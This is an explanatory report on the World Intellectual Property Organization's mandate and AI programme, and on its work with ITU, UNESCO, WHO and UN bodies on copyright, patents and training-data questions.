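# WIPO's place in UN and international AI governance

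## What can WIPO decide about AI, and what role does it claim?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for intellectual property (IP), the legal rights that people and companies hold over creations of the mind. The main kinds are patents for inventions, copyright for creative works, trademarks for brands, design rights for the look of products, and trade secrets for valuable information that a business keeps confidential. WIPO is based in Geneva and has more than 190 member states. It runs systems that let applicants seek protection for inventions, trademarks and designs in many countries at once, hosts negotiations on IP treaties, and advises governments on their IP laws.

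AI raises IP questions about both a model's training data and its output. A developer who trains a language model usually copies huge numbers of books, articles and web pages. Copyright normally gives the owners of these works control over copying, so the developer needs either permission or an exception in national law. Some countries' exceptions are wider than others. Even where the copying was lawful, a singer whose recordings were used to train a music generator may want a fee, and then someone has to work out how large it is and who collects it.

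On the output side, if a designer types a short prompt and gets back a finished illustration, the copyright might belong to the designer or to the company behind the model, or nobody might own the picture because no human made it. A patent application names an inventor, so a drug company whose AI system picked out a promising molecule has to decide whom to name. *Reflections on the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026) describes several options from a guide for small businesses that WIPO launched that July. A country could recognize the human and the AI as joint inventors, keep the human as sole inventor and make applicants disclose the AI's part, or write a new set of rules for AI-generated inventions.

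Another problem is that developers often treat the make-up of their training data as a trade secret, so a novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books cannot check. The program in WIPO's *Information Session on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a panel on this problem, with dataset provenance, labelling and traceability among the possible remedies.

### Where WIPO's authority comes from

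The convention that established WIPO, signed in Stockholm in 1967, defines IP broadly enough to include all of the questions above. The definition covers literary and scientific works, inventions "in all fields of human endeavor", protection against unfair competition, and every other right that results from intellectual activity in industry, science, literature or art.

WIPO has only limited powers over AI. Under Article 3 of the WIPO Convention, its main objective is to promote the protection of IP throughout the world "through cooperation among States". Article 4 lists the ways it may do this: promote measures that harmonize national laws, encourage states to conclude agreements, help governments that ask for legal assistance, publish studies, and maintain registration services. None of these functions allows WIPO to impose an IP rule on a state that has not accepted it.

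WIPO's member states make its decisions. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, where most decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. In practice members seek consensus, so a few delegations can delay even a minor item. In December 2025 Canada asked the copyright committee for a study of copyright in technical standards. The study would not have been binding, but the proposal "still failed to garner consensus", according to *SCCR 47 Day 4*, an account of the session by the International Publishers Association, an observer. The committee approved a revised version in May 2026.

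Making a treaty is much harder. Norm-setting, in which states negotiate rules or recommendations, starts in WIPO's standing committees, which are permanent bodies of member states. When a committee thinks a draft is ready, it recommends that the General Assembly convene a diplomatic conference, where states settle the final text. The treaty binds only the states that later join it. The copyright committee has discussed a treaty to protect broadcasters since 1998. According to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026), delegations still disagreed in May 2026 on three main areas that stand in the way of a conference. But members concluded two other treaties in 2024, one on genetic resources and traditional knowledge and one on design law.

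WIPO's secretariat cannot shorten this route. Its head, the Director General, must follow the General Assembly's instructions and attends its meetings without a vote. Article 9 of the convention also forbids the Director General and the staff to take instructions from any government or authority outside the organization, and that includes the UN Secretary-General. The Secretary-General could ask WIPO to draw up a licensing scheme for training data, but only WIPO's members could order the work.

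WIPO became a UN specialized agency under a separate agreement with the UN that took effect in December 1974. A specialized agency is an international organization with its own treaty, members and budget, tied to the UN by an agreement. In Article 1, the UN recognizes WIPO as responsible for promoting creative intellectual activity and for helping industrial technology reach developing countries. This role is "subject to the competence and responsibilities" of the UN and its organs, including its trade and development body (UNCTAD), its development programme (UNDP) and its industrial development organization (UNIDO), as well as those of UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, and other UN agencies.

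So WIPO has no monopoly on IP within the UN system, let alone on AI. If UNESCO issues guidance on AI and artists' incomes, or UNCTAD studies how AI patents affect poorer countries, WIPO cannot object that the subject belongs to it alone. Equally, nothing in the agreement allows UNESCO to stop a WIPO treaty. Article 2 handles the resulting overlap through coordination. WIPO accepts that the UN General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council are responsible for coordinating the system, and it agrees to cooperate and to join the bodies they set up for this purpose. Under Article 5, WIPO must put any formal UN recommendation before its own members and report back on the result, but it does not have to adopt the recommendation.

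WIPO's finances add to its independence. Many UN agencies rely mainly on government contributions, but WIPO earns most of its income from fees for using its filing systems. The largest of these is the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) system, which lets applicants seek patents in many countries through a single international application. WIPO had an overall surplus of 224.5 million Swiss francs in the latest two-year budget period, according to Director General Daren Tang's July 2026 report to the member states (WIPO, 2026). It can therefore start an AI forum or build software without asking governments to pay more, although it still needs them to adopt its budget.

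### The four parts of WIPO's AI work

In the same report, Tang compared WIPO's work on AI to the four wheels of a car: a policy forum, a technical forum, AI tools for IP offices, and training and legal advice.

The policy forum is the Global Forum on IP and AI, a yearly meeting where participants hold discussions but do not negotiate. It grew out of the WIPO Conversations, a series that covered all kinds of new technology and drew nearly 17,000 participants from 172 countries. The first Global Forum took place in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. According to China Intellectual Property News' *世界知识产权组织召开首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛* (2026), the agenda covered new legislation, leading court decisions, authorship, inventorship, AI inputs and outputs, and licensing models.

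Wang (2026) reports in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Tang opened the meeting with three questions: what the IP system should protect and reward in the age of AI, how the system itself can adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public can arrive at workable licensing and payment arrangements. Participants broadly agreed that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor, and that IP systems need a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. This agreement is thin, since delegates who want a wide exception for AI training and delegates who want none could both accept it. The forum produced an exchange of views, as WIPO had designed it to do.

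The technical forum is the AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII), which WIPO launched on 17 March 2026. (Tang's July report puts the launch in April, but his launch speech is dated 17 March.) It covers the identifiers, metadata, watermarks, fingerprinting and rights management systems that let people identify, trace and license works. In *Opening Remarks to Launch of WIPO's AI Infrastructure Interchange*, Tang (2026) compared the task to connecting railways that countries had built to different gauges.

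At the launch, Tang also said that the AIII is "not a forum designed to set international norms" and may not dictate policy or impose legal standards on countries. It can let experts compare technical options and report their findings to member states. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII)* (2026), a short brochure, gives examples of questions it could take up, such as how to manage AI-generated outputs and how to distinguish human from AI contributions to a work or an invention. A Technical Exchange Network of experts from companies, universities and civil society does the detailed work. eTrade for all's *WIPO Launches Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* lists some of its members, including the recording artist Imogen Heap, Chris Horton of Universal Music Group and Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Governments can ask questions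 and suggest topics at an annual meeting. WIPO set the first for 11 November 2026, the day after the Global Forum.

At the AIII's launch, the International Authors Forum, which represents writers' organizations, called the technical focus a welcome first phase and asked WIPO to add licensing models "quite soon, please", according to Barone's *IAF Intervention at WIPO's AIII Launch*. Spain's minister had also called for a fair licensing infrastructure. Licensing models need not be binding, and WIPO has published non-binding ones before, but choosing which to present would bring the AIII closer to the question of who should pay whom.

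The third part of the program is software. WIPO already offers a machine translation service, WIPO Translate, and is now building AI tools for national IP offices. It is starting with trademark examination and plans a pilot in a few countries by mid-2027, followed by wider use. WIPO largely has the means to expand that use, since more than 90 IP offices already run their operations on its administration platform, IPAS. Tang has also invited offices that are developing similar tools to share them.

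WIPO also helps governments and businesses. It advises on legislation, trains officials and start-ups, and works with other UN agencies to train African entrepreneurs who use AI in healthcare. In 2025 it released an AI policy toolkit for governments and a guide to generative AI, which together had more than 30,000 downloads by March 2026. This work creates no international rules, but WIPO's advice can influence a national law when a ministry asks for help drafting it.

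### What the standing committees have discussed

States that wanted common rules on AI and IP would have to start in WIPO's standing committees, two of which matter most. According to WIPO's overview of its AI work, the Standing Committee on the Law of Patents (SCP) has considered whether AI-related inventions qualify for patents, who counts as the inventor, and how inventors use AI. The Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR) has gone further into the dispute over training data.

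At its December 2025 session, the SCCR asked the secretariat to study how countries deal with AI training and copyright, including how developers obtain authorization, how owners enforce their rights, and how compensation works. Members made the request on the condition that it implied no commitment to a broader work plan on digital copyright proposed by the Latin American and Caribbean group, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026). The International Publishers Association's *IPA at SCCR 47* describes a fragmented week in which delegations disagreed on several issues and the final talks lasted until 2 a.m.

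The law professor Daniel Gervais updated the committee on the study in May 2026. At the same session, countries including India, Kazakhstan, Mexico and Saudi Arabia presented at an information session on generative AI, according to the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 at WIPO*. The committee scheduled the substantive debate on the study for its next session, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 Blog Day 5* reports that, at the close of the May session, the Latin American and Caribbean group complained about the lack of progress and the image it gives of WIPO.

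Indonesia has come closest to asking for binding rules on AI. In December 2025 it proposed a "legally binding instrument" on copyright royalties in the digital environment, a subject wider than AI. By May 2026 the proposal had a weaker title, which referred to draft elements for "a possible International Instrument", and members had mixed reactions to it.

No treaty negotiation on AI and IP has begun. Ken-Ichiro Natsume, an Assistant Director General of WIPO, said in July 2026 that the organization would naturally support international cooperation but that its member states had not agreed to start such talks. *Reflections on the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, which reports his remark, also says that other speakers at the summit thought private licensing deals between AI developers and rights holders were spreading faster than legislation, and that court decisions might gradually bring countries'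 approaches closer together. If they are right, a future treaty might mostly codify what companies and judges had already settled.

### Disputes over WIPO's role

*From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes WIPO for having the AIII running and the examination tools in development months before the Global Forum, where members would discuss the AI program as a whole. It also raises the questions of how states will oversee the work and whether decisions about metadata and identifiers will influence later policy choices.

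WIPO replies that the AIII sets no policy, reports regularly to member states and leaves policy to the standing committees. There is also some evidence that members had notice. International Publishers Association's *SCCR 47 Day 4* mentions a presentation of the AIII to the copyright committee in December 2025, over three months before the launch. This answers fairly well the charge that WIPO acted without its members' knowledge, but less well the worry that the AIII could narrow later policy options without making any rule. For example, if the industry settles on a standard tag with which authors can refuse AI training, a government that would rather require developers to ask permission first might find every system on the market built around refusal.

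The United States wants WIPO to do fewer things. Squires (2026), who heads the US patent and trademark office, argued in *Remarks by John A. Squires before the 2026 WIPO Member State Assemblies* that filing and registration systems are the best way to promote IP, that WIPO's mandate and energy have limits, and that the organization must decide "what not to do". He did not criticize the AI program by name, and he urged WIPO to use AI to modernize its filing systems, so he would presumably welcome at least some of the planned software. His call for restraint seems more likely to affect the forums and the advisory work, especially as he wants more of the money from PCT filings to go back into the PCT system.

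WIPO's limited mandate would be a weak legal argument against the AI program, because the 1967 convention lists studies, legal assistance and the encouragement of agreements among WIPO's functions. It would be stronger as an argument about priorities, since members adopt the budget and can decide to spend little of it on a given function. Other members want the AI discussions to continue, and the European Union called this a high priority in its position for the July 2025 Assemblies.

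By contrast, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, argued in its *SC Statement to 68th WIPO Assemblies, 8 July 2026* that WIPO, as a UN agency, has a duty to serve development, and that lawmakers should weigh IP protection against public needs such as affordable teaching materials and medical technology. Squires and the South Centre can each cite a founding text. The 1967 convention refers to promoting the protection of IP, which is close to Squires's wording, while the 1974 agreement with the UN ties WIPO's work to economic, social and cultural development. The two texts are compatible, but they support different budget priorities. According to *No Breakthroughs at WIPO*, the United States proposed in 2025 to remove every reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from WIPO's budget, and the budget committee could not agree and referred the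 matter to the Assemblies.

Third World Network, an advocacy group, makes a harsher case. Gopakumar (2026), in *General Statement delivered by Third World Network (TWN)*, noted that low- and middle-income countries paid 97.9 billion dollars in IP royalties in 2023 and received 16.6 billion, and called IP a possible "new instrument of extraction". Payments were almost six times receipts, but the figures leave out what these countries gained from the technology and works they licensed, so they don't show whether IP helped or hurt them. Tang replies that the benefits are spreading, citing strong growth in investment in intangible assets in India, the Philippines and Brazil.

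Gopakumar's statement is about IP in general and does not mention AI, but any scheme to pay for training data would raise the same question. Such payments could bring new income to musicians and writers in poorer countries whose work AI companies now use without paying. They could also go mostly to the large publishers and record labels that own big catalogues and can afford to negotiate.

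## How does WIPO work with ITU, UNESCO and WHO on AI?

WIPO publicly presents much of its joint work on AI at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has run the series since 2017. More than 50 UN bodies take part, and Switzerland co-convenes the event. The summit combines a conference, a trade fair and competitions. The July 2026 program, described in ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), included robotics demonstrations, start-up contests, a film festival and discussions of technical standards. Ministers attend but don't negotiate there. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in the same convention center that week, is a separate process.

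At the AI Governance Day of the 2024 summit, Tang joined the heads of ITU and the United Nations University on a panel about using the UN system to govern AI. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he also described IP as "a means to an end", the ends being jobs, entrepreneurship and development. That description is closer to the development language of WIPO's 1974 agreement with the UN than to the language of WIPO's founding convention.

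A year later, the main political summary did not mention IP, copyright or WIPO. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) made ten points about the summit's governance talks, on subjects such as transparency, energy use and access to computing power. Its call for transparency in "data practices" could cover the disclosure of training data, but it did not connect this to authors' rights. The statement was not binding, so the omission did not harm WIPO, but it suggests that the chairs saw IP as a side issue.

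WIPO had a larger part in the 2026 summit. Its session on AI, creativity and ownership included Time, Warner Bros. Discovery and The Atlantic. According to *Reflections on the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, the participants disagreed on much but accepted that different creative sectors need different rules. For example, a record label might license a fixed catalog of songs, while a newspaper might prefer to sell continuing access to its latest articles.

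At a session for AI entrepreneurs, WIPO launched *Learning Machines*, its guide for small businesses. The guide covers the options on inventorship, how to protect an AI system, when a business may train on copyrighted material, and whether the business can own what the system produces.

The summit gives WIPO a large audience but no new authority. The week as a whole drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries. In its closing statement, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), ITU highlights a new commission of political and business leaders and a group on AI agents. IP appears in the statement only in a link to a news item about health.

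### The health initiative

WIPO works most closely with other agencies on health. In 2023 ITU, the World Health Organization (WHO) and WIPO launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health. According to WIPO, ITU works on technical standards, WHO gives guidance on safe and ethical use, and WIPO deals with IP.

Suppose a start-up has software that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The software must read the image formats that hospitals use, which is a question of technical standards. Regulators will want evidence that it works on local patients, and WHO has published guidance on this. The company must also decide whether to patent its method, keep it secret or license it. These issues affect one another, because a regulator may ask for documentation that the company wants to keep confidential.

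In July 2025, WHO, ITU and WIPO published a brief on AI in traditional medicine, according to Indian Pharma Post's *WHO, ITU, and WIPO release new report on AI use* (2025). The subject suited WIPO, whose members had concluded a treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge the year before. ITU's *Intellectual property strategies for AI-enabled health innovation* reports that a longer guide for inventors, companies and universities followed on 9 July 2026.

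The main advice in this guide, WIPO's *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026), is to combine several kinds of protection. A company might patent a method for guiding an ultrasound scan, keep its datasets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as trade secrets, and rely on copyright for its code. It might also release less important tools as open source to win trust. Each choice has drawbacks. A patent usually lasts no more than 20 years and obliges the company to publish how the invention works. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but protection ends once the secret is out.

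The guide arranges these choices by stage, from the first idea to global expansion. At the start, a company should limit access to its plans and settle who owns them. When it trains its model, it needs agreements about its data, and when it seeks regulatory approval, it should check that its patent claims match the intended medical use. Patent requirements also vary by jurisdiction. In the United States, an applicant must show a practical application beyond data processing, while the European Patent Office looks for a technical effect, such as a more accurate diagnosis.

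The three agencies support this advice with eight company case studies, compiled from public information. None of the eight companies relied on a single kind of IP. This is weak evidence for the advice, since companies that failed may have used the same mix. The agencies also found that companies with regulatory approval did better in acquisitions and partnerships. Approval may reassure buyers, or companies with better products may find it easier to get both approval and deals.

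Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* explains two arrangements the guide suggests for poorer countries. With field-of-use licensing, a company divides its rights by region or medical purpose. For example, it could keep exclusive sales in Europe while a Kenyan partner supplies the same algorithm in East Africa. With differential pricing, poorer health systems pay less for the same cloud service.

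Both arrangements, like everything in the guide, are voluntary, so they reach patients only where the owner agrees. They also don't help if the model works badly on local patients. Alain Labrique of WHO said at the summit that imported models are often trained on data from populations in high-income countries. The guide leaves out pharmaceutical policy, where disputes over patents and access to medicines have been fiercest. This omission probably made it easier for three agencies with different constituencies to agree on a text.

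According to *Reflections on the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, participants at the session where the agencies presented the guide cautioned against assuming that stronger IP protection is always desirable. Whether formal rights help depends on a company's size, sector and strategy. A small company might do better to spend its money on a clinical trial than on patents in ten countries. If WIPO takes Tang's phrase about means and ends seriously, it should sometimes advise a company to file fewer patents.

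### Joint training and shared software

WIPO and ITU also set up a clinic that advises AI start-ups and small firms on managing their IP, according to IIPLA's *WIPO and ITU Launch IP Management Clinic* (2026). In Africa, WIPO has a smaller program of its own alongside the joint training for healthcare entrepreneurs. For the 2026 GITEX technology fair in Kenya, it offered ten AI companies one-on-one sessions of 45 minutes to an hour with IP experts. An hour of good advice can keep a founder from signing away valuable data, but training ten companies can do little for a country's AI industry as a whole.

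WIPO has shared its translation software with other UN bodies for more than a decade. In 2012, WIPO and UN staff described a prototype for the UN's translators. It used a system that WIPO had built for patent texts and retrained on UN documents. WIPO later worked on a version for the International Maritime Organization. The evidence that WIPO has shared its transcription tool is weaker. WIPO announced live captions in 20 languages for its Global Forum in November 2026, but the Forum is WIPO's own meeting.

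### Watermarks and metadata

The agencies have cooperated less on tools that identify and trace digital content. On 31 May 2024 ITU held a summit workshop on how to tell AI-generated media from human work. Tobias Bednarz, a copyright lawyer at WIPO, spoke there about the difference between copying works to train a model and producing output that resembles an existing work, according to ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024). The workshop led to the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which ITU convenes with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

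ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* gives WIPO no seat in the collaboration's management. It reserves the seats for ITU, ISO, IEC and three technical groups: the Internet Engineering Task Force, the JPEG image standards group, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a way to attach a verifiable history to a file. Yet the collaboration's aims include support for authorship and the rights of content owners. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists an IP specialist, Li Wenyu, from a Chinese research academy, among the leaders.

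In 2025 the collaboration published a map of more than 30 standards and specifications, available in the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*. The map covers identifiers, watermarks, statements of rights and the history of files. Some entries let owners refuse the use of their work for AI training, including robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should not access. The group's chair, Sala, reports in *Building trust in AI-generated media* that the group added a paper in July 2026 on how laws in different regions deal with generative AI.

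WIPO's AIII covers much of the same subject matter. WIPO's *Framework for the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Technical Exchange Network (TEN)* (2026) also asks its experts to map existing tools, and lists watermarks, provenance and owners' preferences as possible topics. But ITU's group mainly wants to help people tell whether a picture or video is genuine, while WIPO is more concerned with identifying and supporting rights owners. WIPO's list therefore also includes tools that trace which training works influenced an output, and methods for removing a work's influence from a trained model.

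There is no sign of formal coordination between WIPO's network and ITU's collaboration. WIPO's framework gives ITU, ISO and IEC no role, and it mentions C2PA only as an example the experts could learn from. ITU's 2026 presentation *AI for Good* names WIPO as a partner in the health initiative but lists only ISO and IEC for the authenticity work. Informal contact is easy enough, since a standards body can apply to join WIPO's network and ITU's collaboration accepts liaison officers from other organizations. But WIPO's experts meet in private, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice duplicated work.

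The groups could recommend incompatible solutions. For example, a photographer might mark her pictures with one opt-out signal while AI developers build their systems to recognize another. Since both groups are making inventories of existing tools, a shared inventory would be an obvious and easy first step.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's work overlaps more with WIPO's because UNESCO also sets norms on culture and copyright. In November 2021 its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The text is not legally binding, but UNESCO expects members to report on how they apply it.

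The Recommendation deals with IP mainly in one paragraph of its policy area on culture. Under that paragraph, states should promote research on AI and IP, including "whether or how to protect with IP rights" works that people make with AI. They should also assess how AI affects the owners of works that developers use for training. States need only study these issues, so they could follow the paragraph in full and then either require payment for training data or allow its free use.

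Beyond IP, the same policy area recommends that states train artists to use AI, guard against concentration in cultural markets, and work with technology companies to make local content easier to find. It also covers endangered languages and the effect of automated translation on human expression.

A group of 24 experts appointed by UNESCO's Director-General wrote the first draft of the Recommendation in 2020, and government representatives negotiated the final text in 2021. WIPO was not an author. UNESCO consulted widely on the text, so WIPO's staff may have commented, but it is unclear whether they influenced the paragraph on IP.

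### Copyright and cultural rights

UNESCO was making copyright rules before WIPO existed. In 1952, states adopted the Universal Copyright Convention under UNESCO's auspices for countries unwilling to join the older and stricter Berne Convention, which WIPO now administers. The United States was the most important of these countries. Its law required formalities such as a copyright notice, which Berne does not allow as a condition of protection. As a compromise, the 1952 convention allowed the © symbol with the owner's name and the year to satisfy such requirements in every member country.

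This convention lost most of its practical importance after the United States joined Berne in 1989 and the World Trade Organization required its members to follow most of Berne's rules in 1995. New copyright treaties now come from WIPO. UNESCO has worked more through cultural policy, especially under its 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which affirms states' right to support their own culture.

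UNESCO has brought AI into this work. AI was one of the main themes at its world conference on cultural policies in Barcelona in September 2025, where an independent expert group reported on AI and culture. In February 2026 UNESCO published a global report projecting that by 2028 generative AI would reduce music creators' income by 24% and audiovisual creators' income by 21%. These projections depend heavily on how often audiences and clients will accept AI output in place of human work. A government that believes them could respond with license fees for training data, which is WIPO's field, or with grants and quotas for local artists, which is closer to UNESCO's.

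UNESCO also does more on AI overall than WIPO. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists 729 projects from 53 UN entities. It has 34 pages on UNESCO and five on WIPO, though the length of an entry partly reflects how much the agency chose to report.

The two agencies' work is based on different ideas of what needs protecting. An IP approach starts from the owner of a work, while a cultural-rights approach starts from everyone's right to take part in cultural life. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets out that right alongside the right of authors to benefit from their work.

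If a company trained a music model on old recordings of folk songs in a language with few speakers, an IP lawyer would look for the owners of the songs and recordings, check whether an exception covers the training, and work out the price of a license. If the copyright has expired, the company may owe nothing. Someone concerned with cultural rights would also ask whether the community agreed, whether any of the songs are sacred, and whether its members can use the finished model. A cultural-rights approach could restrict uses that copyright allows, but it could also permit uses that an owner would refuse, such as letting a school build a language-learning tool from a commercial archive.

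The two approaches overlap in practice. WIPO's members have negotiated over traditional songs and designs for more than 20 years but have not agreed on a treaty that protects them. WIPO's tools for payment and refusal also serve some cultural rights. But in a comment on the AIII's launch, the Centre on Knowledge Governance points out that advocates of "public AI" want more from AI infrastructure, including democratic governance, broad access and accountability to communities.

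The choice of agency also affects which governments take part. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, was outside UNESCO when the Recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023 but has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026. It remains a member of WIPO. Without the United States, UNESCO's members might agree more easily on strong protection for artists, but they would have less influence over the companies that train AI on artists' work.

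## What place do the UN's own AI bodies and texts give to intellectual property?

Besides the programs of individual agencies, the UN has several bodies and texts that deal with AI as a whole. Some texts, written by UN officials and outside experts, give IP a modest place. Governments negotiated others. They included one cautious line on IP in a March 2024 resolution, and in 2025 they left IP off the list of themes for the UN's yearly dialogue on AI.

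### The Inter-Agency Working Group and its white paper

UN agencies coordinate their AI work through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which a committee of senior UN officials set up in October 2020. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, more than 50 UN entities are members, and ITU and UNESCO provide the secretariat. The group shares information and prepares joint papers but makes no rules for states.

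In October 2023 senior UN officials asked the group to find out which existing UN rules and institutions could help govern AI. It surveyed 57 UN entities, and 45 replied, including WIPO. The result was the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). The respondents had named more than 50 laws and other instruments, in fields ranging from human rights and disarmament to copyright and patents.

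An annex lists four treaties under WIPO's name. The Berne Convention protects authors' rights in literary and artistic works. The Rome Convention covers performers, record producers and broadcasters, while the Beijing Treaty covers performers in films and other audiovisual works. The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) is the basis for WIPO's international patent filing system.

All four bind the states that have joined them, but they settle few of the disputes about AI. Berne comes closest to doing so, because it allows exceptions to authors' control over copying only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the author's interests. A government that lets developers train on books without permission has to argue that its exception passes this test, and lawyers disagree about which exceptions do. The PCT settles much less, because it governs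 how people file patent applications, and each country still decides what it will patent and whom it accepts as an inventor.

The selection is a little odd because it leaves out the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which countries negotiated with digital works in mind. That treaty covers software, databases and the electronic information that identifies a work and its owner, which is close to the subject of the AIII. The working group described its list as indicative, so perhaps whoever answered the survey for WIPO kept the answer short. The list also includes no WIPO document about AI, though it includes several from each of UNESCO, WHO and the children's agency UNICEF.

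The annex marks WIPO's treaties as "interrelated with AI", and most of the human rights and labor treaties as "applicable to AI". The difference probably means little, because the main text discusses the WIPO treaties among the legal frameworks that states could apply to AI, and the working group said that it had sorted the instruments only to make the analysis easier.

The main text has one substantial paragraph on IP, which raises the use of copyrighted material to train language models, the uncertainty over patents for inventions that people develop with AI, and a problem with patent disclosure. A patent applicant must explain an invention well enough for another specialist to reproduce it, which is difficult if the invention depends on a model that nobody fully understands. The working group offered no answers. In an annex on risks, it observed that interpretations of the fair use of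 data were diverging.

The survey also asked which AI risks the UN should deal with first. Most entities put data bias, discrimination and the widening digital divide among their top three. Misinformation, deployment without proper safeguards and cybersecurity came next. IP does not appear in the published highlights.

### One line in a General Assembly resolution

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the United States led the drafting and that more than 120 other states backed the text. The resolution is a recommendation and does not bind states.

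Paragraph 6 of the UN General Assembly's draft *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) asks states to encourage "appropriate safeguards to respect intellectual property rights, including copyright-protected content". It asks them to do so "where appropriate and relevant", in line with their national priorities, and "while promoting innovation".

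The wording has so many qualifications that almost any national law complies with it. Four of the draft's sponsors have different rules on AI training, yet none would have to change its law. Japan and Singapore allow a good deal of training without the copyright owner's permission, while France and Germany let owners opt out of commercial training.

The language on human rights is much firmer. The draft calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It has no equivalent for IP, such as a call to withdraw models trained on pirated books.

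Two other passages affect IP without naming it. One encourages watermarks, labels and records of where content came from. Its stated purpose is to help people recognize manipulated content, and it doesn't mention paying or crediting the owner. The other concerns technology transfer to developing countries, which the draft repeatedly says should take place "on mutually agreed terms". In practice, a company with a patented or secret method can set its own price for sharing it or refuse to share it at all. This condition may matter more than the line on copyright to a government that wants to build its own AI industry.

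The preamble takes note of work by ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. It does not mention WIPO.

### The High-level Advisory Body's plan for training data

The UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), discusses training data in more depth than either of the earlier texts.

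The report draws on the white paper, and therefore on WIPO's survey reply. Its chart of UN-related instruments repeats the four WIPO treaties and adds TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on IP. The addition is useful because a government can in principle take another to the WTO's dispute system over a breach of TRIPS and win the right to retaliate in trade, while WIPO's treaties have no comparable means of enforcement.

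The advisory body's main proposal on the subject is a "global AI data framework", the sixth of its seven recommendations. The body compared the current market for AI data to a "wild west", where some companies take whatever they can and hide it in opaque algorithms, and others sign exclusive deals for access. The framework would provide shared definitions, common standards for tracing where training data comes from, and model agreements for sharing data across borders. It could also include marketplaces for anonymized data, and data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people who supplied it.

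The advisory body gave the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) as an example of an agency that could start this work. UNCITRAL drafts model laws on matters such as electronic commerce. WIPO would not lead the work but would help with it, as would the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

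UNCITRAL is a sensible choice if the main obstacle is a lack of good contracts. Suppose a start-up in Dakar wants to use a broadcaster's archive of Wolof recordings to build a speech recognition tool. A model agreement would save both sides legal fees and help them agree on the price and permitted uses. But whether the start-up needs the broadcaster's permission to train on the recordings would still depend on copyright law.

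The advisory body deliberately avoided that question. Its framework would create no new data-related rights and would not prescribe how existing rights apply internationally. But the answer greatly affects the archive's value. If the start-up may lawfully copy the recordings anyway, it will pay only for convenience, quality or access to material that is not online.

In principle, the advisory body favored paying data holders and creators. It wrote that wider access to good training data, together with ways to compensate them, "might be the most important enabler of a flourishing AI economy". It noted that WIPO was already considering copyright and the protection of indigenous knowledge.

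WIPO has a small role elsewhere in the report. The advisory body wanted WIPO to take part in a proposed exchange on AI standards, which ITU and three other standards organizations could lead. It also suggested that a new AI office at UN headquarters borrow staff from agencies such as ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD, but did not name WIPO.

The advisory body also drew on a poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, which UN staff ran in May 2024. More than half were concerned or very concerned about violations of IP rights, such as companies profiting from protected works without paying for them. But these violations ranked in the lower half of the 14 risks. The top risk was damage to the integrity of information, which worried 78% of the experts.

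### From the Global Digital Compact to the Panel and the Dialogue

In September 2024, the month of the advisory body's final report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, much as the advisory body had proposed in its first two recommendations.

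CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global* describes several months of negotiations in New York over how the two would work. The negotiations ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years. They review existing research and issue one summary report a year, and may also issue shorter briefs on particular themes. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could, for example, assess how AI affects illustrators' incomes but could not tell governments to introduce a license fee.

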